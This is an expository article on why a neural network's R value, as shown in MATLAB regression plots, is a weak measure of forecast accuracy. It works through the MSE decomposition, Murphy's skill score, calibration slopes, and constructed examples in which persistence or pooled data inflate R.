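# The correlation coefficient (R value) as a measure of neural network forecast accuracy

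## The R value and the regression plot

The correlation coefficient, which neural network software prints as the R value, is a number from -1 to 1 that describes how closely two lists of numbers follow a straight-line relationship. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights, that a computer tunes until the function reproduces a set of known examples. Researchers use these networks to forecast things like share prices, chemical concentrations and power cuts. They often report the R value between a network's forecasts and the actual values, and treat a high R as a sign of accuracy. How well R measures accuracy depends on what the calculation includes.

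Readers of neural network papers usually find R in the title of a small scatter plot, with a dashed line and a solid line running through the dots. Many of these plots come from MATLAB, MathWorks' technical computing program. MathWorks' *Analyze Shallow Neural Network Performance After Training* shows a typical set of three for a network that estimates people's body fat, and the plot for test data is titled "R=0.87068".

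### Outputs, targets and new cases

Every dot in the plot is one case. Its horizontal position is the target, the observed value that the network ought to match, and its vertical position is the output, the value that the network produced. Output minus target is the error for that case. (MATLAB subtracts the other way round, which changes the sign of an error but not its size.)

It matters a good deal which cases the dots represent, because a network with enough weights can reproduce its training examples almost perfectly and still do badly on new ones, a failure called overfitting. Developers therefore divide their data before training, usually into three sets, as Hagan, Demuth and Beale explain in the textbook *Neural Network Design*. The program uses the training set to adjust the weights. It also tracks the error on the validation set and stops training when that error has risen for a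 fixed number of rounds. The test set is not used until training ends, when the errors on it give an estimate of future performance. By default, MATLAB randomly assigns 70% of the cases to the training set and 15% to each of the others, which causes problems when the cases are successive hours or days.

Hagan and colleagues recommend separate regression plots for the training, validation and test sets, as well as one for all the data. If the training plot looks good but the validation and test plots look poor, the network has probably overfitted. If only the test plot looks poor, the test cases may lie outside the range of the training data. A single R for all the data hides these differences, and under the default split 70% of the cases it covers were used for training. In an earlier edition of MathWorks' *Fit Data with a Shallow Neural Network*, for instance, R over all the data is above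 0.96, although the average squared error on the test set is nearly three times that on the whole data set.

There is also a difference between fitting and forecasting, which the plot does not show. In a fitting problem the network estimates one quantity from others that are available at the same time, such as a house price from the local tax rate and crime rate. The answer already exists, and somebody could go and check it. A forecast concerns a value that does not exist yet. The network works from past values of the same series, so that

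$$y(t) = f\big(y(t-1), \ldots, y(t-d)\big)$$

where $d$ is the number of past values it uses; MathWorks' *Shallow Neural Network Time-Series Prediction and Modeling* gives this form and a variant that adds the past of a second series. The order of the cases now matters. And the forecaster always has a cheap guess to hand, the last observed value, which has no counterpart in the house-price problem.

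The textbook treats the two jobs separately, down to the checks it prescribes after training. For fitting it recommends the regression plot and R. For forecasting, Hagan and colleagues set R aside and ask whether the errors $e(t)$ are correlated with each other over time, or with the inputs. Their reasoning is that if today's error helps to predict tomorrow's, then the network has left something predictable in the series, and a better network could use it. The test is to compute, for each time lag $\tau$, the average product of errors that lie $\tau$ steps apart:

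$$c(\tau) = \frac{1}{n-\tau}\sum_{t=1}^{n-\tau} e(t)\,e(t+\tau)$$

At lag zero, the autocorrelation of the errors is the mean of the squared errors. At every other lag it should be close to zero, and the textbook's approximate 95% limits are $\pm 2c(0)/\sqrt{n}$. The MathWorks time-series tutorial uses the same check, though the app it describes also displays R values, which come from one-step-ahead forecasts. Researchers who judge a forecast by its R are thus using a check that the toolbox's developers described for fitting.

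### The formula, and the errors it does not contain

Write $y_i$ for the output and $t_i$ for the target in case $i$, let $n$ be the number of cases, and let a bar stand for a mean. The R value is the Pearson correlation coefficient:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (t_i-\bar t)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (t_i-\bar t)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

The numerator multiplies each target's deviation from the average target by the corresponding output's deviation from the average output, then adds up the products. The sum is large and positive if outputs above their average go with targets above theirs. The denominator rescales the sum to lie between -1 and 1. The formula never subtracts a target from an output.

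The common measures of error start from exactly that subtraction:

$$\text{bias} = \bar y - \bar t \qquad\qquad \text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i-t_i)^2$$

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\text{MSE}} \qquad\qquad \text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |y_i-t_i|$$

Bias is the average signed error, so it is positive if the network forecasts too high on average. MSE is the mean squared error, which MATLAB's fitting networks minimise in training by default. RMSE is its square root, and MAE is the mean absolute error.

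Suppose a network forecasts noon temperatures of 12, 11, 15, 17 and 20 degrees over five days, and the measured temperatures are 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18. The errors are 2, -1, 1, 1 and 2. Their mean, the bias, is 1 degree, because the one low forecast partly cancels the high ones. The MAE ignores signs and comes to 1.4 degrees. The squared errors add up to 11, so the MSE is 2.2 squared degrees and the RMSE is about 1.48 degrees. The two 2-degree errors account for 8 of that 11 because squaring gives large errors extra weight. For this reason, Hagan and colleagues describe absolute error as the more robust choice when the data contain one or two outliers.

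The products of the distances add up to 44, and the squared distances add up to 40 for the targets and 54 for the outputs. So R is 44 divided by the square root of 40 × 54, or about 0.947. R has no unit, which is surely part of its appeal. Someone who doesn't know whether 1.48 degrees is a large error for this town can still see that 0.947 is close to 1.

### Reading the plot

MATLAB's command for the picture is plotregression. It marks each case as a dot and draws two lines. The dashed line runs through all the points where output equals target, so a perfect network would put every dot on it. The solid line is the straight line $y = mt + c$ that fits the dots best in the least-squares sense, with slope and intercept

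$$m = \frac{\sum (t_i-\bar t)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sum (t_i-\bar t)^2}, \qquad c = \bar y - m\,\bar t$$

The slope and R have the same numerator but different divisors. In the temperature example, the slope is 44/40, or 1.1, and the intercept is 15 - 1.1 × 14, or -0.4. When the true temperature is one degree higher, the forecast is on average 1.1 degrees higher.

R describes how tightly the dots gather around the solid line. If R is 1, every dot lies on the line, and if R is near 0, there is no straight-line pattern. R does not measure how far the solid line is from the dashed one, so a reader has to work that out from the slope and intercept. The layout makes this harder because R is in the panel's title, while the slope and intercept are in the label of the vertical axis, in the form "Output ~= 0.93*Target + 1.8".

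MathWorks' *Body Fat Estimation* uses the regression plot as another measure of fit, after the MSE. It advises users to check that the solid line passes close to the bottom-left and top-right corners of the plot and, if it doesn't, to train the network further or add hidden neurons (its internal computing units). The plot also helps users find individual bad cases. In the test panel, where R=0.87068, the network's output for one person was near 35 while the target was about 12, and MathWorks tells the user to check whether that person's data fall outside the range of the training data.

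### From postreg to plotregression

The plot is older than the command that draws it now. In the early 2000s MATLAB users called a function with the name postreg, which took the outputs and targets and returned three numbers in this order: slope, intercept, R. The example in MathWorks' *Post-Training Analysis (postreg)* (2005) has a slope of 0.9874, an intercept of -0.0067 and an R of 0.9935. MathWorks goes through all three. A perfect fit would have slope 1 and intercept 0, the example comes very close to both, and R is close to 1, "which indicates a good fit". With the slope and intercept already in place, that conclusion is reasonable. (Anyone reading papers of that period should check the legend, because the old plot used a dashed line for the fit and a solid line for perfection.)

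MathWorks' reference page for the same function, *Postprocess the trained network response with a linear regression*, describes R=1 as "perfect correlation". Its example trains a network with five hidden neurons on five cases and then computes R on the same five cases. MathWorks correctly presents this as a check on the quality of training, but it does not measure how well the network would predict new cases.

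MathWorks introduced plotregression in release R2008a, in March 2008. It overlapped with postreg for a while, and the guide for release R2010b, Beale, Hagan and Demuth's *Neural Network Toolbox 7 User's Guide* (2010), still has a section on postreg. R2010b also introduced a function named regression. According to MathWorks' *regression*, it returns the same three numbers as postreg, but with R first. The plot takes its R from regression, as Lucas García (2012), in *corrcoef*, explained to a user on MathWorks' help forum, and the result is almost identical to that of corrcoef, MATLAB's general correlation function. A neural network's R value is therefore the ordinary correlation coefficient.

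The R2026b edition of MathWorks' *plotregression* labels the command "To be removed", and MathWorks' *Transition Legacy Neural Network Code to dlnetwork Workflows* lists dozens of other functions that will also be removed, including regression, the old training function and the toolbox's own mse and mae. MathWorks explains that the old network objects are poorly suited to modern work and that their replacements support a wider range of designs, reasons unrelated to correlation. In the version history, it advises users who want a regression plot to draw one with the general commands plot and scatter.

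MathWorks' *Time Series Modeler*, new in release R2026a, replaces the old forecasting app. It reports RMSE and MAE for its neural networks, and R is not among the listed results. If the network uses past values of the series, the app reports both measures for forecasts one step ahead and for longer runs in which the network uses its own forecasts as inputs. Given a single series, it uses the last part for validation instead of time steps chosen at random. MathWorks does not present these changes as a judgement on R, but users who want an R value will have to compute it themselves. Published regression plots will still be read for a long time.

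### Two readings of a high R

MathWorks has used R in two different ways. The first is as a definition, in which an R of 1 means that "there is an exact linear relationship between outputs and targets", and an R close to zero means that there is no linear relationship. This is correct, but it applies to straight lines in general, so a network whose every output is double the target plus five also has an R of 1.

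R is also used to judge whether a fit is good. In the earlier edition of its fitting tutorial, MathWorks calls the fit "reasonably good for all data sets" because R is 0.93 or above in each, which is a claim about accuracy. The later edition of *Fit Data with a Shallow Neural Network* keeps this description but omits the figure of 0.93. MathWorks calls the network's response "satisfactory" in both editions, although R for the whole data set is over 0.96 in the earlier one and over 0.87 in the later one. MathWorks does not seem to use a fixed threshold for "satisfactory".

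The textbook mostly uses R to identify poor fits. Hagan and colleagues write that if R or its square is well below 1, the network has not done a good job of fitting the underlying function, because outputs equal to their targets would give an R of exactly 1. (They also call the square of R the coefficient of determination, a name that many forecasters reserve for a different quantity.) But a network with an R near 1 can still fit poorly, as users of the toolbox have found. In *Neural Network Regression Score*, John (2014) told the help forum about a network with an R of about 0.88 whose outputs were all negative and far from the diagonal. He was puzzled because his MSE also looked great, but that may only mean that his targets were small numbers.

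A researcher who concludes from an R of 0.93 that the forecasts are good is making several assumptions. One is that the solid line lies close to the dashed one, as MathWorks confirmed it did in the old postreg example. Another is that the dots come from cases the network had not seen, under the conditions in which it will be used. The easiest to miss is that a forecast with no skill would have scored much lower than 0.93, which is far from obvious for a quantity that barely changes from one day to the next.

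## What correlation measures mathematically and what it leaves out

R does not depend on the gap between the solid and dashed lines in a regression plot, so a forecast with large errors can still have a high R. Suppose the targets are the five noon temperatures from the earlier example, 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 degrees. Forecast A is 25, 26, 27, 28 and 29 degrees, which is between 11 and 15 degrees too warm every day. Forecast B is 11, 11, 15, 15 and 18 degrees, which is never more than a degree out. B is more useful for deciding whether to take a coat, but A has an R of exactly 1 and B has an R of about 0.949.

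### Shifting and stretching the outputs

Suppose someone replaces every output $y_i$ with $a + b\,y_i$, where $b$ is positive. The mean output becomes $a + b\bar y$, so each output's deviation from the mean becomes $b(y_i - \bar y)$. The constant $a$ has already dropped out. The factor $b$ then appears once in the numerator of R and once in the denominator, and cancels:

$$\frac{\sum (t_i-\bar t)\,b(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum (t_i-\bar t)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum b^2(y_i-\bar y)^2}} = R$$

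If $b$ is negative, R keeps its size and changes its sign.

This is often convenient because, as *On Correlation and Prediction Interval Reduction* (2024) points out, R does not depend on the units of either variable. A network that forecasts in Fahrenheit gets the same R against Celsius targets as it would if it forecast in Celsius. But a forecast error that has the same form as a change of units also leaves R unchanged. Forecast A is half the target plus 20, so its points lie on a perfect straight line, but not the line where forecast equals target. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, constructed a similar case, a predictor with a bias of 15 units whose correlation with the targets is still 1.00.

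### What the mean squared error contains

Writing the MSE in terms of R shows how much R leaves out. Let $s_o$ and $s_t$ be the standard deviations of the outputs and the targets (the square roots of their mean squared deviations). For the five temperatures, the squared deviations add up to 40, so $s_t^2$ is 8 and $s_t$ is about 2.83 degrees.

Each error splits into the bias and a remainder:

$$y_i - t_i = (\bar y - \bar t) + \big[(y_i - \bar y) - (t_i - \bar t)\big]$$

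The remainders average zero, so squaring both sides and taking the mean leaves no cross term between them and the bias. The mean product of the two deviations is $R\,s_o s_t$, by the definition of R. So

$$\text{MSE} = \text{bias}^2 + s_o^2 + s_t^2 - 2R\,s_o s_t$$

and adding and subtracting $R^2 s_t^2$ completes the square:

$$\text{MSE} = \text{bias}^2 + (s_o - R\,s_t)^2 + (1-R^2)\,s_t^2$$

The bias term is the error from forecasting too high or too low on average. The middle term, scale, is the error from outputs that vary too much or too little. It is zero when $s_o$ equals $R\,s_t$, which is smaller than $s_t$ unless R is 1, so a forecaster with imperfect information has the lowest error when its forecasts vary somewhat less than the weather. The remaining term is the scatter around a straight line, and it is the only term that R determines once the spread of the targets is known.

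The table shows the formula's results for A, B and the forecast from the earlier example, which had the same targets. The last two columns give r squared and a skill score, explained below.

| Forecast | R | Bias term | Scale term | Scatter term | MSE | r squared | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 25, 26, 27, 28, 29 | 1 | 169 | 2 | 0 | 171 | 1 | -20.4 |
| B: 11, 11, 15, 15, 18 | 0.949 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
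| Earlier: 12, 11, 15, 17, 20 | 0.947 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.83 | 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.73 |

A is an extreme case that wouldn't fool anyone for long. The bottom row is more worrying because it looks ordinary. Its R differs from B's by 0.002, which no reader would notice, but its MSE is nearly three times B's.

Because the bias and scale terms in the decomposition cannot be negative, R also sets a lower limit on the RMSE of $\sqrt{1-R^2}\;s_t$, but no upper limit. At an R of 0.93, a level MathWorks once described as a reasonably good fit, the RMSE is at least 37% of the targets' standard deviation. The lower limit falls slowly as R rises, from 87% of the standard deviation at an R of 0.5 to 50% at an R of about 0.87. The limit on squared error falls somewhat faster, but according to the paper on prediction intervals, R must still reach 0.71 to account for half the variance.

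### Murphy's skill score

An MSE of 2.2 squared degrees is hard to interpret without a baseline. A simple baseline is to forecast the average target, 14 degrees, every day. Its MSE is the variance of the targets, $s_t^2$, which is 8 here. A skill score, $1 - \text{MSE}/s_t^2$, is the fraction of that error a forecast removes. It is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one that matches the baseline, and negative for a worse one.

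Dividing the decomposition by $s_t^2$ gives the result that the meteorologist Allan Murphy (1988) derived for weather forecasts:

$$\text{skill} = R^2 - \left(R - \frac{s_o}{s_t}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{\text{bias}}{s_t}\right)^2$$

Murphy called the middle term a measure of conditional bias, since a forecast with the wrong spread is too high on some kinds of day and too low on others, and the last term a measure of unconditional bias. For forecast A, R squared is 1, and subtracting 0.25 for conditional bias and 169/8, or 21.1, for unconditional bias leaves a skill of -20.4. Forecasting 14 degrees every day would have been far better, although R is undefined for that forecast because its outputs have no spread, which makes the denominator zero.

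Since both deductions are squares, the skill cannot exceed r squared. A forecast reaches this maximum only when it has no bias and $s_o = R\,s_t$. Murphy and Epstein (1989), in *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification*, described the square of the anomaly correlation used by weather forecasters as a measure of "potential rather than actual skill". River modellers call the skill score against the mean the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency. *Decomposition of the mean squared error and NSE performance criteria* (Gupta, Kling and colleagues, 2009) shows that r squared is its maximum once the bias and the spread take their best values.

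To turn potential into actual skill, a forecaster has to replace each output with

$$\bar t + R\,\frac{s_t}{s_o}\,(y_i - \bar y)$$

This operation is called linear recalibration. For forecast A, it means doubling every output and subtracting 40, which recovers the five targets exactly. But the formula uses the mean and standard deviation of the targets, which the forecaster doesn't have for days that haven't happened yet.

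Murphy saw the 1988 decompositions as evidence of "fundamental deficiencies" in the correlation coefficient as a measure of performance. Murphy (1995), *The coefficients of correlation and determination as measures of performance*, concluded that R and r squared by themselves "do not provide an adequate basis for drawing firm conclusions" about how good a forecast is or which of two is better. Forecasts A and B show both problems, since R makes A look perfect and ranks it above B. Murphy did not say that the coefficients are useless. R squared is one of the three terms in the skill formula, and current software such as climpred, a package for checking climate predictions, still calculates the score from those terms.

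### r squared and the coefficient of determination

The skill score against the mean is also the coefficient of determination as usually defined, which is one minus the ratio of the sum of squared errors to the sum of squared deviations of the targets from their mean. Most people write it as R², but it can differ greatly from the square of the R in the plot. Forecast A has an r squared of 1 and a coefficient of determination of -20.4. In the case that Baygin and colleagues constructed, the coefficient of determination is -5.136.

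On 14 February 2023 a MATLAB user named Joan asked the company's help forum whether the R in the regression plots needs squaring, apparently in two places, and the replies conflict. In *In a Neural Network Regression Plot R means R^2?*, the answer is to square it, and the result is the coefficient of determination. In *How to calculate the coefficient of determination R^2 of a Neural Network?*, a user called "the cyclist" warns that the two are not always equal and that the coefficient can be negative, so it needs a calculation of its own. The cyclist's advice is the right one. The reply comes with an example in which the correlation is 1 and the coefficient of determination is about 0.03. (The code actually correlates the predictions with the input variable instead of with the actual values. The correct R is 0.992, which makes the point just as well.)

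People confuse the square of R with the coefficient of determination because the two are equal when a straight line with an intercept is fitted by least squares and evaluated on the same data. The fitted values then have no bias, and their standard deviation is exactly $R\,s_t$, so both deductions in Murphy's formula are zero. Introductory statistics deals mostly with this case, so textbooks can use the two names interchangeably without harm.

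A neural network for fitting is in nearly the same situation on its training set. Its final step is normally a weighted sum plus a constant, so training can shift and stretch the outputs. If training reaches the lowest possible MSE, no further shift or stretch can reduce the error, though early stopping leaves the network slightly short of that point. On new cases, which are the ones that matter, the bias and scale terms need not be zero.

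### The slope of the fitted line

Because R leaves out bias and scale, the obvious remedy is to read the slope and intercept as well. MathWorks once advised, correctly, that a perfect fit has slope 1 and intercept 0. But when forecasts are imperfect, a slope closer to 1 is not necessarily better.

A forecast is calibrated if the outcomes average $x$ over all the cases where the forecast is $x$. Gneiting and Resin (2021) write in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* that a user can take such a forecast "at face value". Forecast B is calibrated. The temperatures were 10 and 12 on the two days when it predicted 11, 14 and 16 on the two days when it predicted 15, and 18 on the day when it predicted 18.

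A straight line fitted to *targets* as a function of *outputs* therefore has slope 1 and intercept 0 for B. Economists have tested forecasts in this way since Mincer and Zarnowitz proposed it in 1969, as Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, explain. But MATLAB's regression plot has the targets on the horizontal axis, and its line gives outputs as a function of targets. The two slopes are

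$$\text{targets on outputs: } \frac{R\,s_t}{s_o} \qquad\qquad \text{outputs on targets: } \frac{R\,s_o}{s_t}$$

and their product is $R^2$. If the slope of targets on outputs is 1, the slope in MATLAB's plot has to be $R^2$. For B the label on the axis would read "Output ~= 0.9*Target + 1.4", and a reader who had learnt to look for slope 1 would see a forecast that is too warm on the cold days and too cool on the warm ones.

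Stretching B's outputs around their mean by a factor of 1/0.9 to "correct" the slope gives 10.67, 10.67, 15.11, 15.11 and 18.44 degrees. The slope in the plot is now exactly 1 and R is unchanged, but the MSE has gone up from 0.80 to 0.89. In general, stretching a calibrated forecast until the plotted slope is 1 divides its MSE by $R^2$, so the increase is larger when R is lower.

The two lines are useful for different questions, as Gupta and colleagues show with a model of the Pitten River in Austria that has an R of 0.86. The slope of observed flow on simulated flow is 0.96, so a reader can more or less trust a simulated flow. The slope of simulated on observed flow is 0.77, so the model tended to understate floods that did occur. A forecaster who cares mainly about floods may reasonably want outputs that vary more than $R\,s_t$, even though this raises the MSE. For everyone else, a good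 forecast should have a slope below 1 in a regression plot.

The body-fat network in MathWorks' documentation is a useful test of this reading. In the training panel, R is 0.911 and the slope is 0.82. In the test panel, R is 0.871 and the slope is 0.93. The network's outputs are better scaled on the training cases than on the test cases, even though the test slope is closer to 1. R squared is 0.83 in training, very close to the slope, as expected when training has brought a network near its minimum error. In the test set it is 0.76, well below the slope.

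Dividing each slope by R gives the ratio $s_o/s_t$. In training the ratio is 0.90, close to the ideal of 0.91. In the test set it is 1.07, so the outputs vary more than body fat does, and the ideal is 0.87. For a person in the test set whose output is 10 points above the average output, actual body fat is on average about 8 points above the average target.

By Murphy's formula, the excess spread lowers the test skill by about 0.04, from a potential 0.76 to 0.72 at best. The MSE is 24.2 on the test set, roughly double the 12.3 on the training set, and the scale term can account for at most 14% of the test MSE. Most of the rest is scatter, which rescaling the outputs would not fix. The test set also has only 38 people, including the bad case that MathWorks singles out, whose output is about 23 points too high. That error alone contributes about 14 to the test MSE, more than half of the total,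 and the high output also adds to the spread. The test outputs do vary too much, but a sample this small is weak evidence of how the network would behave on new people.

Calibration alone is not enough either. Forecasting 14 degrees every day is calibrated, since the days average 14, but useless. For a calibrated forecast the MSE is $s_t^2 - s_o^2$ (8 − 7.2 = 0.8 for B), so calibrated forecasts that vary more have smaller errors. *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* (2026) gives a general version of this result and uses the constant mean as an example of a calibrated prediction with a large error.

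### The case for R

A defender of R can accept this algebra and still argue that a measure of forecast skill should leave out bias and scale, because they are easy to correct, and focus on what is hard to improve. A linear recalibration needs only two numbers, which anyone can estimate from a record of past forecasts, but it cannot add information that the forecast lacks. A lecture on forecast verification at ICTP, the international physics centre in Trieste, similarly describes mean bias as easy to correct from past forecasts and correlation as the hardest part to improve.

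There is a theorem behind the argument. Let $x$ stand for the inputs, $g(x)$ for any forecast made from them, and $\mu(x)$ for the conditional mean, which is the average target over all cases with inputs $x$. The conditional mean is the forecast with the lowest possible expected squared error. Once the inputs are fixed, $g(x)$ is fixed too, so it can vary together with the target only to the extent that it varies together with $\mu(x)$. In symbols, the covariance of $g$ and $t$ equals the covariance of $g$ and $\mu$, and dividing by the standard deviations gives

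$$\text{corr}(g,t) = \text{corr}(g,\mu)\cdot\frac{\sigma_\mu}{\sigma_t} \;\le\; \frac{\sigma_\mu}{\sigma_t}$$

No forecast from a given set of inputs can have a higher correlation with the target than $\sigma_\mu/\sigma_t$, the standard deviation of the target's conditional mean divided by the standard deviation of the target. This limit is called the correlation ratio, and *On Conditional Correlations* (Yu, 2018) gives the formula. The conditional mean reaches the limit, and still does if it is multiplied by a positive constant or has a constant added to it. *REAL* (2026), a paper on training language models to grade text, uses this result to argue that a model trained to estimate the conditional mean will also have the highest possible correlation.

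The equation also splits R into two factors. One describes how closely the forecast follows the best possible forecast. The other describes how predictable the target is from these inputs, which doesn't depend on the network. When two forecasts have the same targets, the second factor is the same for both, and the one with the higher R will have the lower MSE after an ideal linear recalibration. In that sense, ranking A ahead of B by R is correct. For example, a forecast that is always half the temperature plus 20 has an R of 1, and recalibration would remove all of its error.

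*Potential root mean square error skill score* (Mayer and Yang, 2024) compares 32,400 sets of day-ahead solar power forecasts, each covering a year at 15-minute intervals and each from a different chain of physical models. Some did best on MAE and others on RMSE, because the forecast with the lowest squared error varies less than the observations, while the one with the lowest absolute error has a spread closer to theirs. Measured against a blend of the average and the last observed value, the best forecasts for RMSE had a skill of 36.1% and the best for MAE had 33.7%. With a skill score computed from correlations alone, the figures were 36.4% and 36.1%. The forecasts therefore contained almost the same information, and most of the apparent difference came from whether their makers had aimed for low MAE or low RMSE.

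Financial data provide a clearer example, though with a different error measure. Dimitriadis and Puke compared two forecasts of the next day's variance in S&P 500 futures returns from 2008 to 2022. The forecast that used prices from within the trading day scored 1.775 and the other scored 2.522, where lower is better. The better forecast failed the Mincer-Zarnowitz calibration test, which the other passed easily. According to their decomposition, miscalibration raised the better forecast's score by 0.034, while its extra information lowered the score by about 0.78. Anyone who required a forecast to pass the calibration test first would have chosen the worse one.

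This defence of R is sound, but it depends on someone recalibrating the forecasts, using cases other than the ones in the plot. Naveh, Miller and Keinan (2026), in *Cell-Type-Specific Expression Is Hard to Predict from Bulk*, provide a rare measurement of how accurate forecasts are after this is done. Their neural network estimates how active a gene is in one type of cell from a measurement of the whole tissue. In one check, the median squared correlation was 0.232, but the median coefficient of determination was -0.012, slightly worse than forecasting the mean. In another check, they fitted the recalibration on one group of tissue donors and applied it to others, which raised the median coefficient of determination from 0.006 to 0.139. This gain supports the claim that R reflected information that the raw error concealed, but 0.139 is well below 0.232, the figure a reader would have got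 by squaring R. The comparison is rough because the two checks split the data differently.

Part of such a shortfall is simply the price of estimating the line. The potential MSE, $(1-R^2)s_t^2$, assumes the best possible slope and intercept for the very cases under evaluation. If forecasts and errors are roughly normal, a line fitted to $m$ earlier cases has an expected squared error on new ones that is larger than the error around the true line by a factor of

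$$\left(1+\frac{1}{m}\right)\frac{m-2}{m-3}$$

The penalty is 2% with 100 past cases, 11% with 20, and 80% with five, as in the temperature example. More flexible corrections need even more data. Dimitriadis and Puke use a straight line partly because the popular alternative, a curve constrained only to keep rising, is prone to overfitting. But a straight line cannot correct a curved relationship. Outputs of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 would unambiguously identify the five temperatures, yet their R is only 0.83, so R understates the information they contain.

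Drift is harder to deal with than a shortage of data. Suppose a forecaster has learnt to double forecast A and subtract 40, and the next week the network's outputs run 1.5 degrees higher for the same weather, perhaps because a sensor has aged. The correction doubles the drift, so the corrected forecasts are 3 degrees too warm each day. Their MSE is 9, worse than the 8 from always forecasting the average. R is still exactly 1 within each week, because adding the same amount to every forecast doesn't change it, which is also why R didn't reflect the original bias.

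Many forecasts go straight from the network to the person who acts on them. If a grid operator buys reserve power according to tomorrow's demand forecast without correcting it, any bias can lead them to buy the wrong amount. Mayer and Yang acknowledge this limit of their score, which they tell readers to treat as what a forecast could achieve after a proper correction. Some of their solar forecasts had high potential skill but large actual errors because they were heavily biased.

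## Constructed series: how persistence, trends and pooled data raise R

Artificial data are a good way to test whether a high R reflects real information in the forecast, because the builder of a series knows exactly how much of it can be forecast. It is easy to build cases where R is above 0.8 and the forecast contains almost nothing its users didn't already know.

### A series that mostly repeats itself

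Take a series, measured as deviations from its long-run mean, in which each value is 0.95 times the last one plus fresh noise:

$$x_t = 0.95\,x_{t-1} + e_t$$

The noise $e_t$ is independent of everything before it. In units where $x_t$ and $x_{t-1}$ both have variance 1, the term $0.95x_{t-1}$ has variance 0.95² = 0.9025, so the noise has variance 1 − 0.9025 = 0.0975.

The persistence forecast for $x_t$ is $x_{t-1}$, so its R value is the correlation between neighbouring values. Multiplying the equation by $x_{t-1}$ and averaging removes the noise term and leaves a covariance of 0.95. Both standard deviations are 1, so R is also 0.95. A network that had learnt only to copy its latest input would get a regression plot titled "R=0.95".

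No network could get a higher R on this series. The best possible forecast is the conditional mean, $0.95\,x_{t-1}$, which is the persistence forecast multiplied by a constant, so its R is 0.95 as well. The errors do differ slightly. The best forecast misses by $e_t$, so its MSE is 0.0975. Persistence misses by $x_t - x_{t-1}$, and its MSE is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.95, or 0.10. Knowing the process perfectly therefore reduces the squared error by 2.5% compared with doing no modelling at all. (In the decomposition of the MSE, this 0.0025 is the scale term, since persistence forecasts vary a little too much.)

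The forecast looks much weaker when judged on changes. The best forecast predicts a change of $-0.05\,x_{t-1}$, and the actual change is the same quantity plus the noise $e_t$. The predicted and actual changes have standard deviations of 0.05 and $\sqrt{0.10}$, or about 0.316. Because the noise is independent of the prediction, the correlation between predicted and actual changes is the ratio of these standard deviations, about 0.16. If the noise is normally distributed, the forecast gets the direction of the next move right about 55% of the time.

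The same algebra works for any series of this type. If neighbouring values have a correlation of $\rho$, persistence has an R of $\rho$, and the best forecast reduces the MSE of persistence by a fraction $(1-\rho)/2$. When $\rho$ is 0.99, that reduction is half a percent. So on such series a higher R goes with less room for a model to improve on persistence, although people tend to read it as a sign of a more useful model.

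Persistence is a poor benchmark at longer horizons. The correlation between the last value and the value $h$ steps ahead is $0.95^h$, and once it drops below 0.5, at 14 steps, forecasting the mean has a smaller MSE than repeating the last value. Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, described when each of these forecasts is more accurate than the other, and recommended a blend of the two as the reference because it is more accurate than either. In this series the best blend weights the last value by $0.95^h$ and the mean by $1 - 0.95^h$, which is the best possible forecast. At 14 steps its MSE is 26% lower than that of persistence, but both have an R of 0.49.

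If the 0.95 becomes 1, the series is a random walk, and persistence is the best possible forecast. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) write in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* that any model that beats it in a test has done so by pure chance. They name stock prices, wind power and wind speed as series that come close to a random walk. On average, the variance of a random walk over $n$ steps is about $n/6$ times the variance of one step. The R of persistence is therefore roughly 0.97 over 100 steps and 0.997 over 1,000, although the typical forecast error is the same.

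### Why a forecast that trails by one step looks accurate

A line chart makes such forecasts look convincing. Suppose a chart 15 cm wide and 7.5 cm high shows 200 steps of the 0.95 series, with the height covering five standard deviations. The persistence forecast is the same curve moved 0.75 mm to the right. Its errors are vertical distances, typically 0.316 standard deviations, or nearly 5 mm. But where the curve is steep, readers look at the nearest part of the other line, which is less than a millimetre away to the side. Hewamalage and colleagues describe this illusion and suggest a scatter plot of forecasts against actual values instead, because it drops the time axis.

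A scatter plot removes the sideways illusion, but with an R of 0.95 its dots would still lie close to the diagonal. On series like this one, the reader has to rely on error measures and a comparison with the no-change forecast, as Hewamalage and colleagues also write. More training would not stop the forecast from trailing, since the best forecast of this series also trails by one step.

The textbook check for forecasting networks, which looks for correlation between successive errors, doesn't help here because a persistence forecast, which copies the last value, passes it. The errors of persistence are the changes in the series, and neighbouring changes are almost uncorrelated, at −0.025. A correlation that small would fall outside the approximate 95% limits only with more than 6,400 cases.

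### Pooling seasons, places and products

Suppose a quantity averages 0 in one season and 100 in the other, and the targets scatter around these averages with a standard deviation of 20. The outputs scatter around the same averages by the same amount, but independently of the targets. Within each season, R is 0 apart from sampling error.

Put equal numbers of cases from both seasons into one plot, and the overall average becomes 50. Every case belongs to a season whose average is 50 away from that, which adds 50², or 2,500, to the variance of the outputs, to the variance of the targets and to their covariance. The independent scatter adds 20², or 400, to each variance and nothing to the covariance. So

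$$R = \frac{2500}{2500+400} \approx 0.86$$

The network's forecasts have an RMSE of $\sqrt{800}$, about 28, whereas forecasting the average for each of the two seasons would give an RMSE of 20. Yet the network's regression plot shows two clusters of points with a line that appears to fit them reasonably well.

Differences in size have an even stronger effect. Suppose three towns have average daily electricity demands of 10, 100 and 1,000 megawatts, and demand in each varies by 10% from day to day. If a network's forecasts have the same averages and also vary by 10%, but independently of actual demand, R is 0 within each town and 0.98 when the towns are pooled. Pooling sales of different products, or pollution readings from different stations, raises R in the same way whenever the differences between groups are large compared with the changes within them.

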